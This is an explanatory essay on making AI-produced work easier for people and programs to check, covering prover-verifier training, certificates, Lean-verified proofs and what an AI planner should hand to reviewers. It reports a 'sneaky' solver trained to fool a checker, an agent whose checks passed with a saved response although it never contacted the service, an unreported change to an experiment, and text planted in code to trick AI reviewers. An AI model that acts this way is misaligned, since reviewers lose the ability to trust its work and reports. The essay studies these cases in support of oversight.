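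A study would have to include some sound plans and count the flawed plans that people reject separately from the sound plans that they accept. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether people were judging plans better or just rejecting more of them. The flaws should also vary, because a list of assumptions may expose a guessed price but probably won't help people find an arithmetic mistake.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than the existing one. Suppose people find 54% of flaws without the written requirements and assumptions, about the rate in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, and 70% with them. Researchers would need about 140 verdicts on flawed plans in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and more if each person judges several plans. The third study had 24 in each condition.

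## Can an AI's work be made easier to check without making it worse?

Researchers can make an AI system's work easier to check by training the system to write clearer solutions, or by having it supply evidence that a simple program can verify. Training for clarity has sometimes made the answers worse, while supplying evidence doesn't have to, but a program can only verify claims that are stated precisely enough.

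### A solver, a misleading solver and a small checker

In prover-verifier training, one model writes solutions and a smaller, weaker model learns to judge whether they are correct. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this method at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers used the weaker model as a cheap substitute for a human reviewer.

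They also trained a solver only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right.

The prover-verifier method has one solver with two roles, and a prompt tells it which role to play. In each round:

1. The researchers train the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, with examples from the original solver and from earlier rounds.
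2. They train the solver against this checker. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the checker finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. They add the new solutions to the checker's examples and start again from the original models.

The sneaky solutions expose the checker's weaknesses and become training data for the next checker. Their mistakes were obvious at first but grew subtler. In one solution, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons and charges each flatmate $100. Its only mistake is the division, which should give 2.875, so the flatmates need 3 gallons and owe $75 each.

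The training aims at two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful solver's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them.
- Soundness: the checker rejects every incorrect solution, even from a solver of the same kind that is trying to mislead it.

Neither property holds perfectly for language models, so Kirchner and colleagues used approximate versions. Training worked with a smaller checker whose original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the solver's. Training became unstable when that fraction was a ten-thousandth, and a checker as large as the solver didn't become harder to fool.

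### What the human judges could follow

To test whether people could also follow the solutions, the researchers asked 75 people to judge them, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions were wrong, so nobody could do well by rejecting them all.

People became slower and less accurate when they judged solutions from the solver trained only for correctness. With the helpful solver, they became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it got many more problems right.

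It was still less accurate than the solver trained only for correctness. This loss is called the legibility tax:

legibility tax = accuracy when trained only for correctness − accuracy when also trained to be checkable

A later paper puts the two figures at 80% and 60%, a tax of 20 percentage points. Kirchner and colleagues thought their own comparison might be too pessimistic, partly because they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

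A pilot study with ten judges found weaker evidence that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the result.

The main result is encouraging for reviewers who are short of time. But most adults could solve these problems in a few minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps reviewers who couldn't have done the work themselves. The experiment also relied on problems with known answers, and an AI planner's task seldom has a single right answer to train on.

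### Leaving the solver alone

Making an AI's work easier to check may make it worse because the same text is both the model's working and its explanation, so training the text to be readable can restrict how the model solves the problem. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to make its working readable, and training another to turn the result into something readable.

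Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. They trained a solver for accuracy, stopped changing it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small checker. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers. These are the results on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Accuracy | Legibility tax |
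|---|---|---|
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% | |
| Solver with a translator | 56.9% | 0.1 points |
| Their rerun of the 2024 method | 22.3% | 34.7 points |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but this was easy to do because its instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's rerun of the older method may also understate how well that method works. They used different models and stopped it after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator. They acknowledge that the older method might have done better if its solver could reason before writing its solution.

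Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows that a shorter translation isn't always easier to check. In the example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers but gives the answer as 126. The missing addition is the only step that would show a reader which answer is right.

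The solver also got 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator had to present those answers too. A translation helps a reviewer only if it makes such mistakes easier to notice.

A translation gives a justification that a reviewer can check, but its argument may have little to do with how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" only in the sense that it keeps the solver's answer.

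### Certificates

Both methods depend on a reader or a trained model to judge the argument, and either can make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may misjudge even a check prescribed in advance. For some claims, a simple program can do the checking instead. The AI system delivers its answer with a certificate (also called a witness), a short piece of evidence that the program uses to confirm the answer.

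Suppose an AI planner has to schedule maintenance at six pumping stations, A to F, over two nights. Each station's underpass closes while the crew works. Some pairs can't close on the same night, because traffic from one has to use the other. The pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D, A–D, D–E and E–F.

Mathematicians would draw this as a graph, with a point for each station and a line for each conflict. A two-night schedule exists if the graph is two-colourable, meaning that every point can be given one of two colours, here representing the two nights, without any line joining two points of the same colour.

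If a schedule exists, it is the certificate. The planner puts A, C and E on Monday and B, D and F on Tuesday. The program confirms that each of the six lines joins a Monday station to a Tuesday station.

Now suppose roadworks create a seventh conflict, between B and F, and the planner reports that no two-night schedule is possible. A reviewer might wonder whether it searched properly. The certificate for this answer is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines:

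B – A – D – E – F – B

The nights must alternate along the loop. If B is on Monday, then A is on Tuesday, D on Monday, E on Tuesday and F on Monday. But F conflicts with B, which is also on Monday. The program only has to check that all five lines are on the list of conflicts and that five is odd.

There is always a certificate, either a valid schedule or an odd cycle. To find it, we put any one station on Monday, then put stations an even number of steps away on Monday and those an odd number of steps away on Tuesday. If the graph is in separate pieces, we do this for each piece. If no line joins two stations with the same night, the schedule is valid. If a line does, it forms an odd cycle with the shortest routes from its two ends back towards the starting station, up to the point where they meet.

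So this check is complete and sound, which the trained checkers were not. Because the program checks only the certificate, the planner can use any method to find its answer, including one that nobody understands, and doesn't have to give up performance to make its work checkable.

With three nights instead of two, a valid schedule is still easy to check. But if no valid schedule exists, nobody knows a kind of certificate that can prove it and is short in every case. A planner may therefore find it much harder to prove that something is impossible, or that no cheaper plan exists, than to show that its plan works.

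### A proof that machines could check before people could read it

For a mathematical theorem, the certificate is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take people years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

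On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function closely connected to the prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of mathematics.)

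According to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one of the independent checkers processed the proof in less than 28 minutes. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the proof, also written with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a "readable" one of 300,000, so the shortest version isn't meant to be the easiest to read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both the original proof and the compact edition.

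Understanding the argument takes mathematicians longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it with help from several AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long, but it still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps. Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components, with trace links to the Lean code.

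People also need a reason to trust the checking program. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people found several in Lean's checkers. In response, Breitner created a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. It was one of several independent programs that accepted the Riemann proof, so one faulty checker is very unlikely to have let an error through.

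### What a person still has to read

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a certain statement. Someone still has to confirm that it is the right statement.

This was manageable for the Riemann proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) wrote that statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

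A formal statement is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although it is false and therefore has no valid proof.

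A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, since a proof of it will pass every check. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of them have Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

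Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra, and a formal proof of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

### Which parts of a plan can have certificates

Certificates for plans have the same weakness. They can show that a plan meets a formal specification, but not that the specification matches what people wanted. If somebody forgot to list the conflict between B and F, the program would accept a schedule that closes both underpasses on the same night. The Huygens specifications had a similar gap.

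To catch this kind of error, a reviewer has to trace each formal condition back to its source. If the list of conflicts came from a traffic survey, for example, the reviewer must judge whether the list reflects the survey and whether the survey is up to date.

In a plan for the pumping stations, the work might divide like this:

| Claim in the plan | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
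|---|---|---|
| No conflicting underpasses close on the same night | The schedule against the list of conflicts | Whether the list is complete |
| The work stays within budget | The sum of the prices | Whether the prices are realistic |
| One pump can handle an ordinary storm | That its capacity of 50 litres per second is more than 40 | Whether ordinary storms still bring only 40 |
| If one pump stops, the software signals the other to start | A formal proof about the code | Whether the real pump will start |
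| Two nights of closures are acceptable | Nothing, unless someone sets a limit | How much disruption is worth accepting |

The claims about storms and pumps also need physical evidence, such as rainfall records and flow tests. Even a proof about the software may hold only if the water sensor works.

The checks in the middle column are worth having because they give the reviewer more time for the last column. But they could also make the whole plan look safer than it is, as the green ticks may have done in the study of reviewers.

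People can move some claims into the middle column by stating them more precisely. If the city decides that no closure may delay an ambulance by more than four minutes, a program can check the schedule against a road map and a table of travel times. Someone still has to judge whether four minutes is the right limit and whether the travel times hold at night with roadworks.

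## What should an AI system have to supply with a plan it proposes?

An AI system should have to supply whatever a reviewer needs to find out where its plan would fail, which is sometimes just a single number and its source.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI planner to move its booking database to a new server overnight. Staff can do without the bookings for 120 minutes. The planner proposes to copy the data, connect the hospital's other programs to the new server and check that everything works, which takes 70 minutes in all. If the final check fails, an engineer restores the old system from a backup. The planner assumes that this takes 25 minutes, so even after a failure at the very end, the old system would be back at minute

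70 + 25 = 95

But if restoring takes 60 minutes, it ends at minute 130 and the plan fails. The steps are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the steps can't tell whether the plan is safe.

The duties below come from engineering practice and from what developers ask of AI tools. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

| What the AI system supplies | How a reviewer can test it |
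|---|---|
| A link from every step to the request | Pick a step and ask what part of the request would fail without it |
| A label on every requirement it added | Look for steps without a link, and ask who else they affect |
| Its assumptions, their sources, and the limits within which the plan works | Work out how wrong an assumption can be before the plan fails |
| The options it rejected, and what would have changed its choice | Change that fact in the request and run the planner again |
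| Every interface the plan touches | Compare the list with a log of what is actually connected |
| Evidence that someone else can rerun | Rerun the result that matters most |
| A record of changes after approval | Compare the finished work with the approved version |
| A package small enough to review | Time a few checks, and send the plan back if the rest won't fit |

### Links to the request and added requirements

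Links to requirements have the best evidence behind them, since people in Mäder and Egyed's experiment solved maintenance tasks faster and more often correctly with them. In the hospital's plan, copying the data is linked to the request to move it, and the final check is linked to the request to lose no bookings. But the planner also deletes cancelled appointments to make the copy smaller, and that step has no link to any request. The IT manager who made the request may see no harm in this, while the finance department needs those records to charge for late cancellations.

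Makers of airliner software must pass such derived requirements to the people who assess the whole system's safety. An AI planner could mark the deletion as its own idea and name the department that should approve it.

Many developers want AI tools to behave this way. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) used answers from 860 Microsoft developers to draw up 35 guidelines for using AI in software engineering. In August and September 2026, they asked 258 other developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer to rate the guidelines. Among those who gave a definite answer, 94% wanted anything AI produces from a design to be traceable to the version that people reviewed, 98% wanted AI to ask for clarification when information is missing, and 84% wanted to bar it from making important design decisions, such as inferring requirements that nobody stated. These are volunteers'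 preferences, and the researchers didn't test whether the guidelines prevent mistakes.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, an experimental programming assistant that asks about such decisions before it writes any code. The programmer states a goal, and Aporia responds with yes-or-no questions and an argument for each answer. For the hospital, it might ask whether the new database should keep cancelled appointments. The answer goes into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and Aporia writes a set of tests for each decision.

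Fourteen programmers each added one feature to a conference website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, with both tools running on the same underlying model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their program followed, such as who could see which papers. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine mentioned that it had raised points they hadn't considered.

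The programmers had made these decisions themselves, so an outside reviewer might get less from the same list. They also rated the tests less useful (3.3 out of 5) than the Decision Bank (4.4).

A planner may also fail to label something it added, and other AI systems can't reliably find the omission. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted 484 conditions from the requirements of 100 software tasks without changing the code. They asked eight AI models to identify the behaviour in the code that the requirements no longer covered. The best score was 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale combining precision and recall. A reviewer therefore still has to look for steps that serve no part of the request.

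### Assumptions and operating limits

The hospital's plan works only if

move time + restore time ≤ 120 minutes

If the move takes 70 minutes, restoring can take at most 50 minutes. If the planner supplies this limit along with its assumption that restoring takes 25 minutes, the reviewer knows how wrong the assumption can be before the plan fails.

The reviewer also needs the source of the 25 minutes. Suppose it was a test two years ago, and the database has since grown to 2.4 times its size. If the restore time grows in proportion, it is now

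25 × 2.4 = 60 minutes

A reviewer who knows the date of the test and the size of the database can work this out in seconds.

The same limit sets the latest moment to abandon the move, which is 120 minutes minus the restore time. If restoring takes 25 minutes, the engineer can decide as late as minute 95, well after the move has finished. If it takes 60, the engineer must decide by minute 60, ten minutes before the final check is complete.

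Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, propose a more systematic way to identify such conditions. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI system write a program from a plain-language description. In their method, the AI also has to argue that the program is adequate by dividing that claim into smaller ones, as in an assurance case. Software then checks whether the smaller claims imply the larger one and tries to prove them from the code. Anything it can't prove goes on a checklist for a person to review, and the program is adequate if every item on the checklist is true.

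The claim that the hospital will have a working system within 120 minutes depends on restoring taking at most 50 minutes, as well as on the 70-minute move. No program can prove how long restoring will take, so the 50-minute claim would go on the checklist.

Murphy and colleagues give the example of a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. One requirement is that its explanations must not accuse anybody. With their method, a reviewer can check this by reading seven fixed phrases, which saves considerable work. But the checklist also includes whether the program's risk weights are appropriate, which is a large part of what the reviewer wanted to know. Murphy and colleagues are still developing the method and have not yet evaluated it.

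A list of assumptions may not help a reviewer much by itself. In the most direct test so far, people who were given one were more confident but did not find more of an agent's mistakes. A limit is probably more useful because the reviewer can compare it with a known value, in this case the most recent restore time.

### Rejected options

Suppose the planner also considered leaving the old server untouched, so that switching back would take only 5 minutes, but rejected this because the hospital would have to pay for both servers for another month. That decision is sensible if restoring takes 25 minutes but bad if it takes 60.

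Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, wants every important choice to come with the condition that would have reversed it. Here it would be: "If restoring takes more than 50 minutes, keep the old server." Lumbroso also proposes a test of whether such a record is informative:

1. Someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts what the planner would choose if a certain fact in the request were different.
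2. The same model then plans from scratch twice, once with the original request and once with the changed one, without seeing the record. The tester compares the results with the prediction.

In the hospital example, the tester would tell the planner that restoring takes 60 minutes. If the planner still chooses the backup, the stated condition may not have influenced its choice, or the planner may have found a faster way to restore. The tester would also change a detail that should not affect the choice, such as the new server's name.

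A record can pass this test and still contain a false fact. For example, the planner may reliably switch options at 50 minutes but be wrong that restoring takes 25 minutes.

Lumbroso's evidence for the proposal comes from personal projects, not a controlled experiment. In one, a draft record included a recommendation to turn off an option in a tool for freeing disk space. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation. The error was easy to catch because the record included the fact that the recommendation relied on.

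### Interfaces and evidence

Other programs also use the booking database, for example to text reminders to patients or check them in. The plan should list these programs, what will change for each, and who is responsible for it. A reviewer can compare the list with the old server's log of connections over the past month. The log can miss a report that somebody runs once a year, so the reviewer should also ask the departments. The case for requiring this list comes from accidents such as the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, not from experiments with AI plans.

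The best evidence for the restore time is a rehearsal, in which an engineer restores last night's backup to a spare server and times it. Reviewers of AI-written code already ask for this kind of evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers from 31 countries and asked which team rule they would change to deal better with AI-written contributions. A third of the 171 usable answers called for evidence suited to the type of change. For database moves, the suggestions included a dry run and a note on how to undo the change.

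The evidence also has to come from the right test. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the coding agent Codex used a saved response to check a connection to an outside service. The checks passed, but Codex had never contacted the service. Rehearsing with a two-year-old backup would be just as misleading.

Lumbroso suggests that every report also name what the AI system did not verify. For the hospital, one line would be enough: "Restore time not measured since the database grew." Of Choudhuri and colleagues' respondents, 83% wanted to bar AI from certifying the quality of its own work. Somebody still has to measure the times, although a program can check their sum.

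### Changes after approval

If the AI agent carrying out the plan skips the final check because the copy is running late, it is no longer following the plan the reviewer approved.

In another, similar case from Sun and colleagues, Codex switched to a different method after a failure during a research task. The switch changed how the experiment generated random numbers, but Codex didn't mention this to the user.

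Sun and colleagues built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to catch such changes. It groups the records of an agent's work by activity, connects each demand with the agent's action and response, and keeps links to the original messages and results. An AI model then reads the graph and looks for decisions the user should check. Codex disclosed the important problem in all five cases they describe when it had this help, and in none when it didn't.

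Five chosen cases can't show how often this works. A better guide is the researchers' test on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The two best models found at least one piece of the relevant evidence in 61% of sessions with the graph and 55% without it. Passing tests is also a weak safeguard, since the researchers made 500 changes that contradicted a program's documentation and still passed its existing tests.

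There may be nobody for the agent to ask in the middle of the night, so the plan should list which changes it may make by itself, such as retrying a failed copy once, and which require it to go back to the old system. Technical limits are safer than instructions for this. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey wanted the tools to enforce approval steps, rather than having them only written in a prompt.

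### A size the reviewer can handle

If the IT manager has 40 minutes and needs 4 minutes to check each important claim, a plan can contain at most ten such claims. A plan with 60 such claims would take four hours to check, so the planner would have to simplify or divide it, or the hospital would have to find more reviewers.

Many reviewers put off work that they can't easily check. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 65% were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change if its description was vague or generic, and 51% if it was very large and not clearly divided. Of the developers who rated the relevant guideline, 92% wanted AI to deliver its work in self-contained pieces.

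Dividing a plan among reviewers can also hide a fault. One reviewer might approve a move that takes 70 minutes and another a restore that takes 60. Each fits into the 120-minute window, but one after the other they take 130 minutes. Somebody still has to review the whole plan, even if only in outline.

Reviewers should be able to reject a plan solely because they can't check it. If they had to find a fault first, a planner could get a bad plan approved by making it long and confusing. Some reviewers might abuse this right to avoid work or to block AI plans they dislike, so a reviewer who rejects a plan on this ground should name the claim they couldn't check and say what would make it checkable.

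### What laws and AI companies require

The closest legal requirement is Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which lists what the maker of a high-risk AI system must document. The list includes the main design choices and the rationale and assumptions behind them.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the EU has postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws is August 2028. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The delay hasn't settled whether the rules are too strict. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the delay only gives the EU more time.

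Even when it applies, Annex IV will cover the design of the AI system, not the plans the system produces. The maker of the hospital's planner could fully document its own design choices, and the hospital would still not know where the 25 minutes came from. A tool for moving databases may not count as high-risk in any case.

The companies' own rules for their models deal more directly with the plan itself. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be honest about what they did and didn't do and how confident they are. Anthropic adds that because Claude works so fast, it may need to take active steps so that people can oversee its work.

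In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, since revised, OpenAI told models doing long tasks to stay within an agreed scope. The scope covers which smaller goals they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when they must stop and ask. That would help with changes to a plan after approval, such as skipping the final check.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. They don't give the hospital a list of what must come with a plan, and a model trained to follow them can still leave something out.

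### Separate systems to propose, evaluate and execute

Eric Drexler's open agency model, described in 2023, assigns proposing, evaluating and carrying out plans to different AI systems. People use the evaluations to choose among the proposals. The systems that carry out the plans then get limited tasks with a fixed budget and deadline. Drexler compares this to how large organisations already divide their work.

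For the hospital, one system might propose both the backup and the option of keeping the old server. Another would look for ways each plan could overrun. The IT manager would choose between the plans, and a third system would get access to only the two servers for 120 minutes.

An arrangement like this depends on a good record, because the evaluator and the manager can judge only what the proposer passes on. The arrangement also gives the manager more than one option, so the proposer can't quietly discard a good one.

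Separating the systems helps less if they make the same mistake. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, warns that agents with the same underlying model, prompt or source documents may make the same errors, so their agreement gives a false impression of reliability. If every evaluator reads the old note that restoring takes 25 minutes, ten evaluators will probably approve the plan as readily as one.

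### Do AI reviewers need the same record?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human code review. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their working time on reviews, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. Since AI writes code faster than people can review it, either the queue grows or reviewers approve whatever looks right. Agents can read the surrounding code, its history and its tests, and can run the tests at any hour.

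Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code that a named person must answer for. The hospital's move would probably count as high-risk.

The criticism of human review is fair, since people failed to fix most of the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. But much of Monperrus's evidence for agents concerns other abilities, such as a benchmark on which they fix more than 80% of reported bugs. Fixing a reported bug doesn't show that an agent can notice an unreported one. Monperrus also concedes that there is no complete defence against text in the code that tricks the reviewing agent into approving it.

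In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested AI reviewers on changes to instruction files for coding agents. They collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about 446 sets of changes, and checked that the concerns were valid. Three AI reviewers then examined the same changes with access to the whole project. Codex raised 1.3% of the human reviewers' concerns, Claude Code 3.2%, OpenCode 3.9%, and the three together 6.9%.

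About a third of the concerns were about something missing, such as a command or a prerequisite. Another 146 were that a rule was too trivial to include, and the AI reviewers raised only one of these.

These figures probably understate how useful the AI reviewers were. The AI got credit only for raising the same concerns as the human reviewer, not for other valid points. A second human reviewer would also miss some of the first one's concerns, though surely not 96% of them. Codex's reviews were often cursory, with nearly a third under 600 characters long. Stronger models also exist now.

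But many of the missed concerns were important. The people who wrote the changes later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers had missed, although Yang and colleagues had decided which concerns were valid partly by whether those people acted on them.

AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark on which individual tools found 20 to 32% of the concerns human reviewers raised, and another on which the best tool scored 73 to 77%.

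A plan is more like an instruction file than code. It is mostly prose, which no compiler can check, and its worst fault may be an omission. An AI reviewer therefore needs at least as good a record as a person. It can add up the times and follow every link without getting tired, but it can't take into account that the finance department uses cancelled appointments unless somebody has written that down.

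The AI reviewers did somewhat better on concerns that they could check against a fact, such as whether a rule was out of date, but even then the best reviewer found only about 7% of these concerns. A statement like "restoring must take at most 50 minutes, and the last test took 25" might help them because they could compare two numbers instead of making a judgement, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

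### Who bears the cost

An AI system can write these records easily, but somebody still has to read and test them. Developers spent ten more minutes reviewing each of Waypoint's more detailed plans, for example. If the hospital's IT staff review 200 plans a year, that adds 33 hours. Rehearsing a restore might take another two hours for each plan that needs it.

A morning without bookings would probably cost the hospital more than that, but most of the 200 plans couldn't do so much damage, so it makes sense to require the full record only for plans that are hard to undo or affect many people. For the others, a link to the request and a way to reverse the change may be enough. NASA similarly requires fewer trace links for less critical software.

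At present, much of the work falls on reviewers. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. One thought it unfair that a change could save its author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. Making the proposer supply the record would shift some of this work back.

Proposers might benefit too, because reviewers are reluctant to accept AI-written changes without an explanation. If the automated tests passed, 52% of respondents would probably accept a person's reorganisation of existing code without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI system's. The true gap may be smaller, since the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

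A reviewer can also become a "moral crumple zone", a term Melo borrows for the person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, even though they had little control over it. An IT manager who signs a 300-page plan late at night could easily end up in that position. The right to reject the plan would help, but only if the manager can use it without being punished for the delay. Some chairs of NASA's independent review boards felt pressure to change their conclusions, and a manager whose boss wants the database moved tonight will probably feel more.
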